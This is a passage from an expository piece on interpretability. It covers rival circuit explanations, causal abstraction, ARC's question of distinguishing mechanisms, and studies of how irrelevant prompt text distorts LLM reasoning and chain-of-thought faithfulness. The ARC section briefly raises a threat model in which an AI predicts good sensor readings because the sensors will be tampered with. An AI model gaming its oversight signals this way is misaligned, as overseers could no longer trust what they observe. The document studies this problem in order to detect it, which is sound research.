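| Find a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | Open |

Finding a small local circuit is easier in one respect than finding a small sufficient input, because we can check a proposed circuit by running it on the listed inputs. To check a sufficient input, we have to establish that the answer stays the same under all its completions. A global circuit is also harder to check, because it has to match the network on all possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap between local and global circuits partly explains why some circuits look faithful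 in tests on a dataset and then fail on other inputs.

The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, and under all five kinds of approximation studied. Counting sufficient circuits is also hard, so when we find one, we can't easily tell how many others exist.

The polynomial-time task in the table is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a *quasi-minimal* circuit. It is easy because we can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the last removal is sufficient, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. The rest of the circuit may still contain any number of unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated method, which removes a component whenever doing so has little effect, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones.

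Minimality is also harder to check for circuits than for strictly sufficient inputs, because adding a neuron to a sufficient circuit can break it. In the table for the five-unit selector, {b-copy, b-unit} outputs 1, but adding the s-copy lowers the output to 0. So even if removing any single neuron makes a circuit fail, removing two together might leave one that works.

Adolfi and colleagues think trained networks could in principle have a structure that makes the search easier, but they see the experiments so far as evidence against this.

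### Many circuits for one behaviour

If an exhaustive search found only one circuit, we would be much closer to knowing which path the network took. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran such searches on networks small enough to list every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit on its own, with all other units and connections removed, and 85 circuits reproduced XOR perfectly.

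They then asked what each circuit computes. An interpretation assigns a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to every neuron, and it is valid if the gates' values match the activations throughout the circuit. One neuron can often match several gates. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. It computes "or" if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", but "and" if we put the cut-off at 1.5. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

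Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searching the network for each. They found 159 places where activations perfectly matched an algorithm's intermediate steps, even when they intervened on those steps. Both algorithms had matches, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

Larger networks had more explanations. As each hidden layer grew from two to five units, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for the algorithm-first search rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, presumably because it left fewer spare units.

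Listing every circuit is impossible for most networks, so Méloux and colleagues examined only part of a larger one. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers, which have three units each. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network must have at least 3,209.

The counts overstate the number of rival mechanisms. The circuit search didn't require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 probably contain others plus a few unnecessary parts. Testing a circuit with the rest of the network removed also counts paths that were inactive in the original network, as in the five-unit selector. But the two different algorithms for XOR passed a stricter test that included interventions, so they are harder to dismiss as double counting.

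Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. One answer is that an explanation is good enough if it helps us predict and control the network, which several explanations may do equally well. Physicists, for example, accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. This standard is reasonable for many purposes, but meeting it doesn't establish whether the network consulted s before it answered. Two explanations that disagree about s can't both be right, however well they predict the output. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also require a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out.

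### Collecting the whole family

Another response is to look for all the minimal circuits instead of choosing one. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* trains a program to propose sets of components. A checker accepts or rejects each set, and the method assumes that any larger set containing an accepted one is also sufficient. A proposal earns credit only for larger sets that no other accepted proposal in the batch covers. Duplicates therefore earn nothing, and neither do sets with unnecessary members if a smaller version is in the batch. A new minimal set earns a reward even if it is larger than the others.

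On eight logical formulas with 14 variables and an average of 18.1 minimal sets each, the method recovered 67% of the sets within its budget. Standard training with a size penalty found about one set per formula, and two alternatives designed to produce varied answers found about a quarter of the sets.

The method was then applied to Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 476 attention heads and feedforward blocks in total. Each search covered one subject from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and replaced the activations outside a proposed circuit with those from another question. A circuit passed if its predictions deviated from the full model's less than a fifth as much as they would with every component replaced. Here are the three families the paper illustrates.

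| Circuits found | Median size | Components used by any circuit | Components used by every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

Someone who found only one circuit of 55 components might describe all of them as the model's mechanism for the subject, although only seven appear in every circuit in that family. Those seven resemble the necessary features of an input, and they are more likely than the others to be necessary to the model. But the search may have missed a circuit that works without some of them. The families may also contain near-copies that differ by one or two interchangeable components, so 14 circuits may represent fewer than 14 different mechanisms.

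Another reason for caution is that the circuits did much worse on new questions. To pass, a circuit had to score above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means that it behaves like the full model and 0 means that it does no better than replacing everything. On questions that the search hadn't used, the circuits averaged only 0.38 over ten subjects, so much of what made them sufficient was specific to the questions used to find them. The count also includes any circuit that fails when we remove one component, but such a circuit may still contain a smaller sufficient one, as in the selector.

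### When the interpretation does the work

*Causal abstraction* is a more demanding test than checking whether a circuit preserves the output. We propose an algorithm with intermediate steps, and a map from the network's activations to the values of those steps. We then run the network on one input, replace the activations that encode a step with those from another input, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. The share of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

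The result depends on which maps we allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text or digital images.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs, so no information about the input is lost.
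- Every layer can take on activations that lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The assumption about lost information helps explain the result. If the activations still identify the whole input, a complicated enough map can calculate any step of any algorithm from them. After an intervention, it can also produce activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. The map itself is then computing the algorithm, so we can't infer from a perfect score whether the network computes it too.

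Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in experiments. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and one of them gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a step that records whether the two names come in the same order both times. With a flexible map, language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters matched the algorithm perfectly before any training, when their weights were still random. The two smallest models matched it even though they never learned the task. (These cases fall outside the proof, which assumes that the network solves the task.)

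The experiments also show that restricting the map helps. For the largest model, a linear map came close to a perfect score only after full training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress. Flexible maps did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, which suggests that they had partly memorised the examples. Sutter and colleagues say that their intuition favours linear maps here, but that they can't justify it formally. A linear map may miss information that a network stores non-linearly.

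The result doesn't apply to the two-unit selector, because its hidden layer loses information about b, which violates one of the assumptions. The layer gives the same activations, 1 and 0, for s = a = b = 1 and for s = a = 1, b = 0. No map, however complicated, can recover from these activations whether a equals b, so we can rule out the idea that f's hidden layer records whether they are equal. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models usually retain information about their whole input, so this kind of evidence may be hard to find in them.

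### Can two mechanisms always be told apart?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has asked whether an efficient procedure can always tell apart two different mechanisms that produce the same output. The question arose from ARC's interest in AI systems that choose actions by predicting sensor readings. Such a system could predict good readings because things will go well or because someone will tamper with the sensors. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores the problem with an example from number theory.

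The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. We pick a smaller number a, raise it to the power n and divide by n. The number passes if the remainder is a:

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n.$$

Every prime passes for every a, but some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, do too. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 561 − 1 = 560. A prime n meets the same condition trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself.

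The same calculation therefore gives the same result for two different reasons. This is harder to detect than which path the selector took, where we only need to see which unit is active. The Fermat test does the same kind of arithmetic on 561 as on a nearby prime, and we can't tell from its output why the remainders agree.

The stronger Rabin–Miller test can tell the two cases apart because it checks intermediate powers that the final result of the Fermat test doesn't show. It uses the fact that 1 has only two square roots, 1 and −1, when we calculate remainders after division by an odd prime. For n = 561 and a = 2, the remainder of 2²⁸⁰ is 1, but the remainder of 2¹⁴⁰ is 67. Since 67 is a square root of 1 and is neither 1 nor −1, 561 can't be prime.

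ARC has no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient procedure can distinguish. But even when such a procedure exists, we may have no way to find it. People knew the Fermat test long before the stronger tests, and there is no obvious way to derive those from it automatically. The post's rough guess is that there is perhaps a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to deal with sensor tampering. The question is hard partly because nobody has precisely defined "distinct mechanisms". ARC gives us a reason not to assume that full access to a network's calculations will always be enough to identify the path it took, though the example doesn't show that this is impossible.

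### Ruling paths out

We can learn something about the path without identifying the complete mechanism. We can use a proposed path to predict what will happen if we interfere with particular units, and a failed prediction counts against that path.

At s = a = b = 1, {a, b} is sufficient in both selector networks, so changing s to 0 leaves the output at 1. To find out whether s affects the path, we can change s while holding some hidden units at their original values. Adolfi and colleagues call fixing an activation this way *clamping*. The second network is g = relu(a + b − 1) + relu(a − b + s − 1) + relu(b − a − s).

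| Network | Intervention at s = a = b = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| f | change s to 0 | 1 |
| f | change s to 0, hold the b-unit at 0 | 0 |
| f | change s to 0, hold the a-unit at 1 | 2 |
| g | change s to 0 | 1 |
| g | change s to 0, hold any of the hidden units at their original values | 1 |

If we hold the b-unit at 0 and change s, the a-unit stops contributing and the b-unit can't take over. If we instead hold the a-unit at 1 and change s, the b-unit adds 1 and the output rises to 2. So in f, s was keeping the a-unit on and the b-unit off. In g, changing s at this point doesn't affect any hidden unit, so it makes no difference which units we hold.

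These interventions show that f does not ignore s on this input, even though {a, b} is sufficient. They also show that the original answer did not come from the b-unit. Holding the b-unit at 0 without changing s leaves the output at 1, while setting the a-unit to 0 and holding the b-unit at its original value lowers the output to 0.

The evidence has limits similar to those of masking. When a = b = 1, no value of s between 0 and 1 makes both of f's hidden units 0, so one of the interventions puts the network in a state that it never reaches on such inputs. That is harmless here because the output only adds the two units, but in a deeper network, later layers might respond strangely to a combination of values that doesn't normally occur. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this problem. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that interventions can activate dormant pathways and so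 misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the resulting explanations can still be useful for prediction and control. That reply defends the explanations well as tools, but it doesn't establish that the network originally used the activated pathway.

We also knew which units to clamp. In a network with millions of units, finding a small group whose clamping changes the output is NP-complete, even for a single input. Testing a proposed group takes only one run of the network, so interventions are much better suited to checking a specific claim about a path than to finding the path.

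## How do irrelevant passages in a prompt affect a language model's reasoning?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. When we change part of a prompt, we can therefore compare the steps as well as the answers. The steps may not match the model's internal computation, but they are much easier to inspect than its hidden units.

A distraction experiment adds an irrelevant passage, meaning one that wouldn't change a careful person's answer, to a problem with a known answer. If the model's answer changes, the original problem wasn't a sufficient set for the model in the strict sense, which requires the answer to stay the same however the rest of the prompt is filled in. If the answer stays the same, the passage may still have changed the steps the model took to reach it.

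### One extra sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) started with 100 school arithmetic problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. In one, the task is to find Jessica's current age, given that she is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years. The researchers added the irrelevant fact that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

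The researchers produced 58,052 problems by varying the topic, names and numbers in the added sentence. They tested a sample of 4,000, mainly on Codex, an OpenAI model of that period.

| Prompting method | Clean problems | With an added sentence | Base problems solved with every added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worked example with steps | 95.0% | 72.4% | 6% |
| Break the problem into subproblems | 94.0% | 77.5% | 18% |
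| Write a program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 5% |
| "Let's think step by step", no example | 44.0% | 29.0% | 1% |

The last column is a harsh measure, because one mistake across about 40 versions of a base problem counts as failure, but it is the closest to strict sufficiency. With one worked example, the model solved 95 of the clean problems, but some irrelevant sentence led it to a wrong answer on at least 89 of them.

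Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy more when they were on the same topic as the problem (63.1% correct) than when they were on a different topic (80.7%). The size of the numbers in these sentences mattered less.

The written solutions show that an irrelevant sentence can lead to errors in more than one way. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. In one solution, Maria buys soap every 10 months and the answer is $960. Another solution repeats the sentence about the neighbour but never uses the 10, and multiplies $8 by 12 to get $96. Searching the calculations for the distractor's numbers would miss the second error.

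Even with irrelevant information in the prompt, at least one of 20 sampled solutions was correct for 99.7% of the problems Shi and colleagues tested. Taking the most common of the 20 answers raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%, while instead telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised it to 77.8%.

### Clauses that might matter after all

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) used distractors that look more relevant. In its best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

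Compared with the original school problems, accuracy fell by 65.7 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, 32.0 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. They also tried prompts that included eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause. Llama 3 8B barely improved, from 18.6% to 19.6%, but Mistral 7B rose from 16.2% to 62.5%. Mistral 7B was the weaker of the two on ordinary problems, but it may have done better with these examples because copying their steps was enough.

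*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) disputes the original study's explanation for the drop in accuracy. The original distractor clauses were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, and GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them irrelevant. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which is a good reason to change his score. With all 945 clauses, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study, but with only the 117 approved ones, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and no loss was statistically distinguishable from zero.

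This is strong evidence against a 30-point drop from truly irrelevant clauses of this type, but 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of two or three points. The choice of auditor also matters, since Claude Opus would have kept 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. A language model auditor might also reject the clauses that tend to mislead language models. The defence doesn't work for the kiwi question, because smaller kiwis still count towards the total.

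### More distractors, longer problems

We can avoid arguments about relevance by building the problem so that we know which facts the answer depends on. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) does this for logical deductions, adding rules that share nothing with the chain the model must follow. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, do it for arithmetic. They generate a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose arrows show which quantities are needed to calculate others. One path leads to the answer, and the distractors are nodes off that path. A program then turns the graph into sentences about, say, the number of supermarkets on a campus.

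Because the graph gives the correct path, a program can grade the written steps as well as the answer. *Step accuracy* requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities already defined. *Path accuracy* requires the solution to include every necessary quantity and no others, but the arithmetic can be wrong. *Answer accuracy* depends only on the final number.

Yang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Path accuracy declined similarly, so the models were choosing different steps as well as making more arithmetic errors.

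They also report that the error rate grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors m:

$$E(m)\propto m^{\delta}.$$

For Grok-3-Beta, δ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. An exponent of 0.49 would mean 3.8 times as many errors with fifteen distractors as with one. Step accuracy shows only a 1.4-fold increase (from 57% wrong to 81%), so the exponent may come from another of the three scores. Either way, distractors did more damage when the problem needed more steps.

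Answer accuracy stayed relatively high. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed format that the models learned from the examples in the prompt. Luck probably also contributes. The problems use arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so there are five possible answers and a random guess is right a fifth of the time, even after faulty steps. A model can also calculate something it doesn't need and still reach the right answer.

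### Reasoning models

Irrelevant passages can still affect models trained to produce long chains of thought. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on eleven datasets covering questions about documents, mathematics and science, software tool use, and alignment. They added an unrelated document, an unrelated conversation, or a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question. The table shows average scores for four of the models.

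| Model | Clean | Random document | Random conversation | Look-alike passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is for the model in the bottom row and depends on the kind of average used. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down, and this model scored 0.8 on a test of retail customer service. With an ordinary average, its drop is about 45%.

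The effect also varies by task. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 4 to 7 points on competition mathematics but fell from 84% to 33% on questions that combine several documents when the prompt included a look-alike passage. Some of these failures may be closer to relying on a bad source than to being distracted by an irrelevant one, since a passage that resembles the evidence may compete with it. The paper's filter removed distractors that could help with the answer, but it didn't check whether the rest could reasonably change it.

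Of the studies here, *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing reasoning with and without an irrelevant passage. Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a version that contains a red herring of about 37 words. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times. Another language model compared their steps with a reference solution and checked whether the final answer followed from the steps. The results below are for prompts that asked for an explanation.

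| | Clean | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning correct | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

When the irrelevant passage changed the answer, it usually changed the reasoning too. The models generally wrote a different derivation that led to the wrong answer, rather than a correct derivation followed by a wrong number, so someone who checked only whether the explanation supported the answer would notice almost nothing wrong.

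Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't detectably reduce the loss from the red herring. The problems are available only on request, so outsiders can't easily judge whether any of the red herrings are ambiguous, as many of the arithmetic clauses were. The table gives averages, so we can't tell from it how often the steps changed while the answer stayed correct.

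### What happens to the written steps

Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote more and got fewer answers right when the distractor was more similar to the question. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer outputs. They conclude that the models spend the extra text checking or using material that looks relevant. That is plausible, but the most similar distractors were probably written to resemble the question and the least similar were probably random documents, so the comparison may reflect the type of distractor as well as its similarity.

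In another test, which used only look-alike passages, the models became steadily less certain about which words to write next as the number of passages increased from zero to ten.

A distractor in the prompt can keep affecting a model's reasoning after the model repeats it. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared irrelevant text with irrelevant objects in pictures. Both lowered accuracy, but only the text made the chain of thought longer. The models restated the irrelevant sentences and then based later steps partly on those restatements. As the number of sentences grew, the models' attention (the weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next) shifted from the prompt to their own earlier steps.

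Irrelevant objects in an image can also end up in a model's reasoning. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned distracting objects more often than the base models they came from, and more often when their answers were wrong. Mentioning the objects may have caused the errors, or the models may have brought them in after the reasoning had already gone wrong.

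An irrelevant passage can also affect a model without changing its answer or its reasoning steps. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) measured the scores that models give to possible next words. Any word that had appeared in the prompt got a higher score, even if it was random. In all but one of the models tested, irrelevant or random text also slightly lowered the score of the correct answer. The output stays the same as long as the correct answer still has the highest score.

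### Finding the part of a prompt that suffices

To find a sufficient part of a prompt, we can delete whole sentences one at a time and rerun the model, much like the input reduction described earlier. Here is the selector as a prompt:

> If the light is on, report Anna's number. Otherwise, report Ben's. The light is on. Anna's number is 7. Ben's number is 7. What number do you report?

If we always keep the rule and the question, the result still depends on which sentence the search tries first, as it did with the original selector. The search can end with either the light and Anna's number or the two numbers.

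Passing the deletion test is weak evidence that an input is sufficient. The model solved the clean arithmetic problems with the irrelevant sentence removed, but it failed on most of them with some other sentence in its place. Deletion also moves the remaining text. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that language models often do worse when the relevant information is in a less favourable position, so removing a useless paragraph can change the answer by moving a useful one.

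*ContextCite* (2024) approaches the problem through probabilities. Suppose a model has answered a query Q, given a context C, with a response R made up of the tokens r₁, r₂ and so on (a token is a word or part of a word). The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(R\mid C,Q)=\prod_i p(r_i\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}).$$

We can delete a sentence from C and recalculate the probability of the same response. If it falls sharply, the sentence supported something in the response. *ContextCite* covers both whole responses and individual statements within them, and the difference matters for the selector. If the response is "The light is on, so I report Anna's number, which is 7", deleting the sentence about the light makes the opening much less likely, even though the model would still answer 7.

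Deleting a passage from the prompt and checking only the final answer's probability can be misleading, because that probability also depends on the earlier part of the response, which may already contain the deleted information. If we delete Anna's number from the prompt but keep "Anna's number is 7, so I report" in the response, the next word is still almost certain to be 7. To find out whether the answer depends on the deleted sentence, we have to let the model write its steps again from the shortened prompt.

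We can also train a model to point out the useful part of a prompt. Lee and colleagues rewarded models both for correct answers and for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information into a marked section of their reasoning. For the smallest of their three models, with look-alike passages in the prompt, the average score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 with the answer reward alone and to 33.4 with both rewards. With random documents, adding the second reward raised the score from 38.1 to about 45. (The paper's table gives 55.5, but that isn't the harmonic mean of the eleven scores beside it.) The marked section resembles the rationales of Lei and colleagues, but the rest of the prompt remains available when the model answers, so the model could copy the right passage and still use something else.

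### When are two outputs the same?

Unlike a classifier, a language model can give different answers to an identical prompt, even at temperature zero, a setting that is supposed to make it always choose the most probable next token. Akimitsu ran each prompt five times at this setting. On clean problems with an explanation, his consistency score implies that the final answer changed an average of about 0.6 times over the five runs. Adding the red herring barely changed that figure.

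This noise is a serious problem for a search that removes sentences one at a time. Suppose a prompt has 20 unnecessary sentences and the model gives its usual answer 80% of the time, whichever of them we delete. If we test each deletion once, the chance of removing all 20 in one pass is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The search can also remove a necessary sentence if the model happens to guess its usual answer without it.

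Repeating each test helps, but it can take many runs. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), telling an 80% success rate from a 70% one takes about 290 runs for each version of the prompt. Repeated runs also require us to decide what counts as sufficient. If a deletion lowers the probability of the usual answer from 95% to 60%, that answer is still the most common, but the deletion has clearly had an effect.

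Free-form answers add another difficulty because sampling rarely produces the same long response twice. If each token in a 100-token response had a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting the same response again would be less than 1 in 30,000. We therefore have to compare meanings instead of words. For a numerical answer, we can extract the number. For an essay or advice, we need a person or another model to judge whether two responses agree, and a lenient judge will accept smaller parts of the prompt as sufficient. Calculating the probability of the original response given the pruned prompt avoids sampling noise, but it penalises a pruned prompt that would lead to the same conclusion in different words.

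### Would the pruned prompt lead to the same reasoning?

Deleting a passage may change the reasoning even when the answer stays the same, as the light-switch prompt shows. On the full prompt, the natural reasoning is that the light is on, so we report Anna's number, which is 7. If we delete the sentence about the light, the natural reasoning is that we don't know whose number to report, so we compare the two numbers and find that both are 7. The full prompt doesn't require this comparison.

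In distraction experiments, passages that people consider unnecessary often change which steps a model writes, so its reasoning on a pruned prompt may not represent its reasoning on the original. But these experiments usually compare a clean problem with a version that has irrelevant text added, and they focus on wrong answers. To test whether the reasoning on a pruned prompt represents the original reasoning, we need cases where the answer stays the same.

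A direct experiment could use problems generated from graphs, as Yang and colleagues do, so that a program can record which facts each solution uses. It should include problems with two valid routes, like the one with the light. For each problem, we would

1. run the full prompt 100 times and keep only problems that the model answers reliably,
2. prune the prompt one sentence at a time, with enough repeats to limit the effect of noise,
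3. run the pruned prompt 100 times and record the facts and steps in each solution,
4. compare the two sets of solutions, using a second batch from the full prompt to measure how much the steps vary anyway.

If the solutions from the pruned prompt differ from the original ones no more than the second batch does, the pruned prompt can reasonably stand in for the original when studying the written reasoning on that problem. Matching answers aren't enough if the solutions differ more than that.

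We should also put each omitted sentence back with a different value. Changing "The light is on" to "The light is off" leaves the answer at 7, but the steps should now use Ben's number instead of Anna's. That switch would show that the sentence was guiding the reasoning, even though the two numbers are sufficient without it. If the steps don't change, the model may have ignored the sentence, or the written steps may not reflect what it did.

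### Which written steps does the answer need?

A set of reasoning steps is sufficient if the model reaches the same answer when we give it only those steps, and a step is necessary if the answer changes when we remove it. *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper, examines which reasoning steps matter.

One way to test whether a model used a reasoning step is to delete the step and let the model continue. But the model still has the prompt, so it may work the step out again. In the kiwi problem, we could delete the line that calculates Sunday's 88 kiwis, and the model could double 44 again and still reach 190. The answer would be unchanged even though the original solution used that line. Similarly, the selector network's b-unit takes over when we change s.

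The other is to *resample*. We cut the chain just before the step, let the model write the rest many times, and separate the continuations that include the step from those that replace it with something different. Suppose 90% of continuations that subtract the small kiwis end in 185, compared with 10% of those that don't. The difference of 80 percentage points measures how strongly the step affects the answer. The text stays natural because the model writes all of it. But if the model tends to return to the same idea a few lines later, the measured effect will be small even for a step that contains the crucial idea.

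The effect of the steps is also easy to confuse with that of the final line. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) separates them by giving a model written solutions to 300 school arithmetic problems in each of four combinations of steps and final line. The table shows the results we would expect if only the steps mattered and if only the final line did.

| Steps | Final line | Accuracy if the steps decide | Accuracy if the final line decides |
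|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | High | High |
| Correct | Wrong | High | Low |
| Wrong | Correct | Low | High |
| Wrong | Wrong | Low | Low |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the explanations. An experiment that corrupts both the steps and the final line can't show which one changed the answer. The paper argues that the final line tends to have the dominant effect on the answer.

*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by showing or hiding the final answer in the prompt. Performance depended much more on whether the answer was visible than on the reasoning steps shown, and models had great difficulty working out the answer from the steps alone. The paper suggests that written reasoning may often be a rationalisation of an answer the model already has. That goes further than the experiment shows, because a model can easily copy a visible answer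 even if it could have reasoned its way there. When no answer is visible, the model has to produce one itself, and its own steps may then matter much more.
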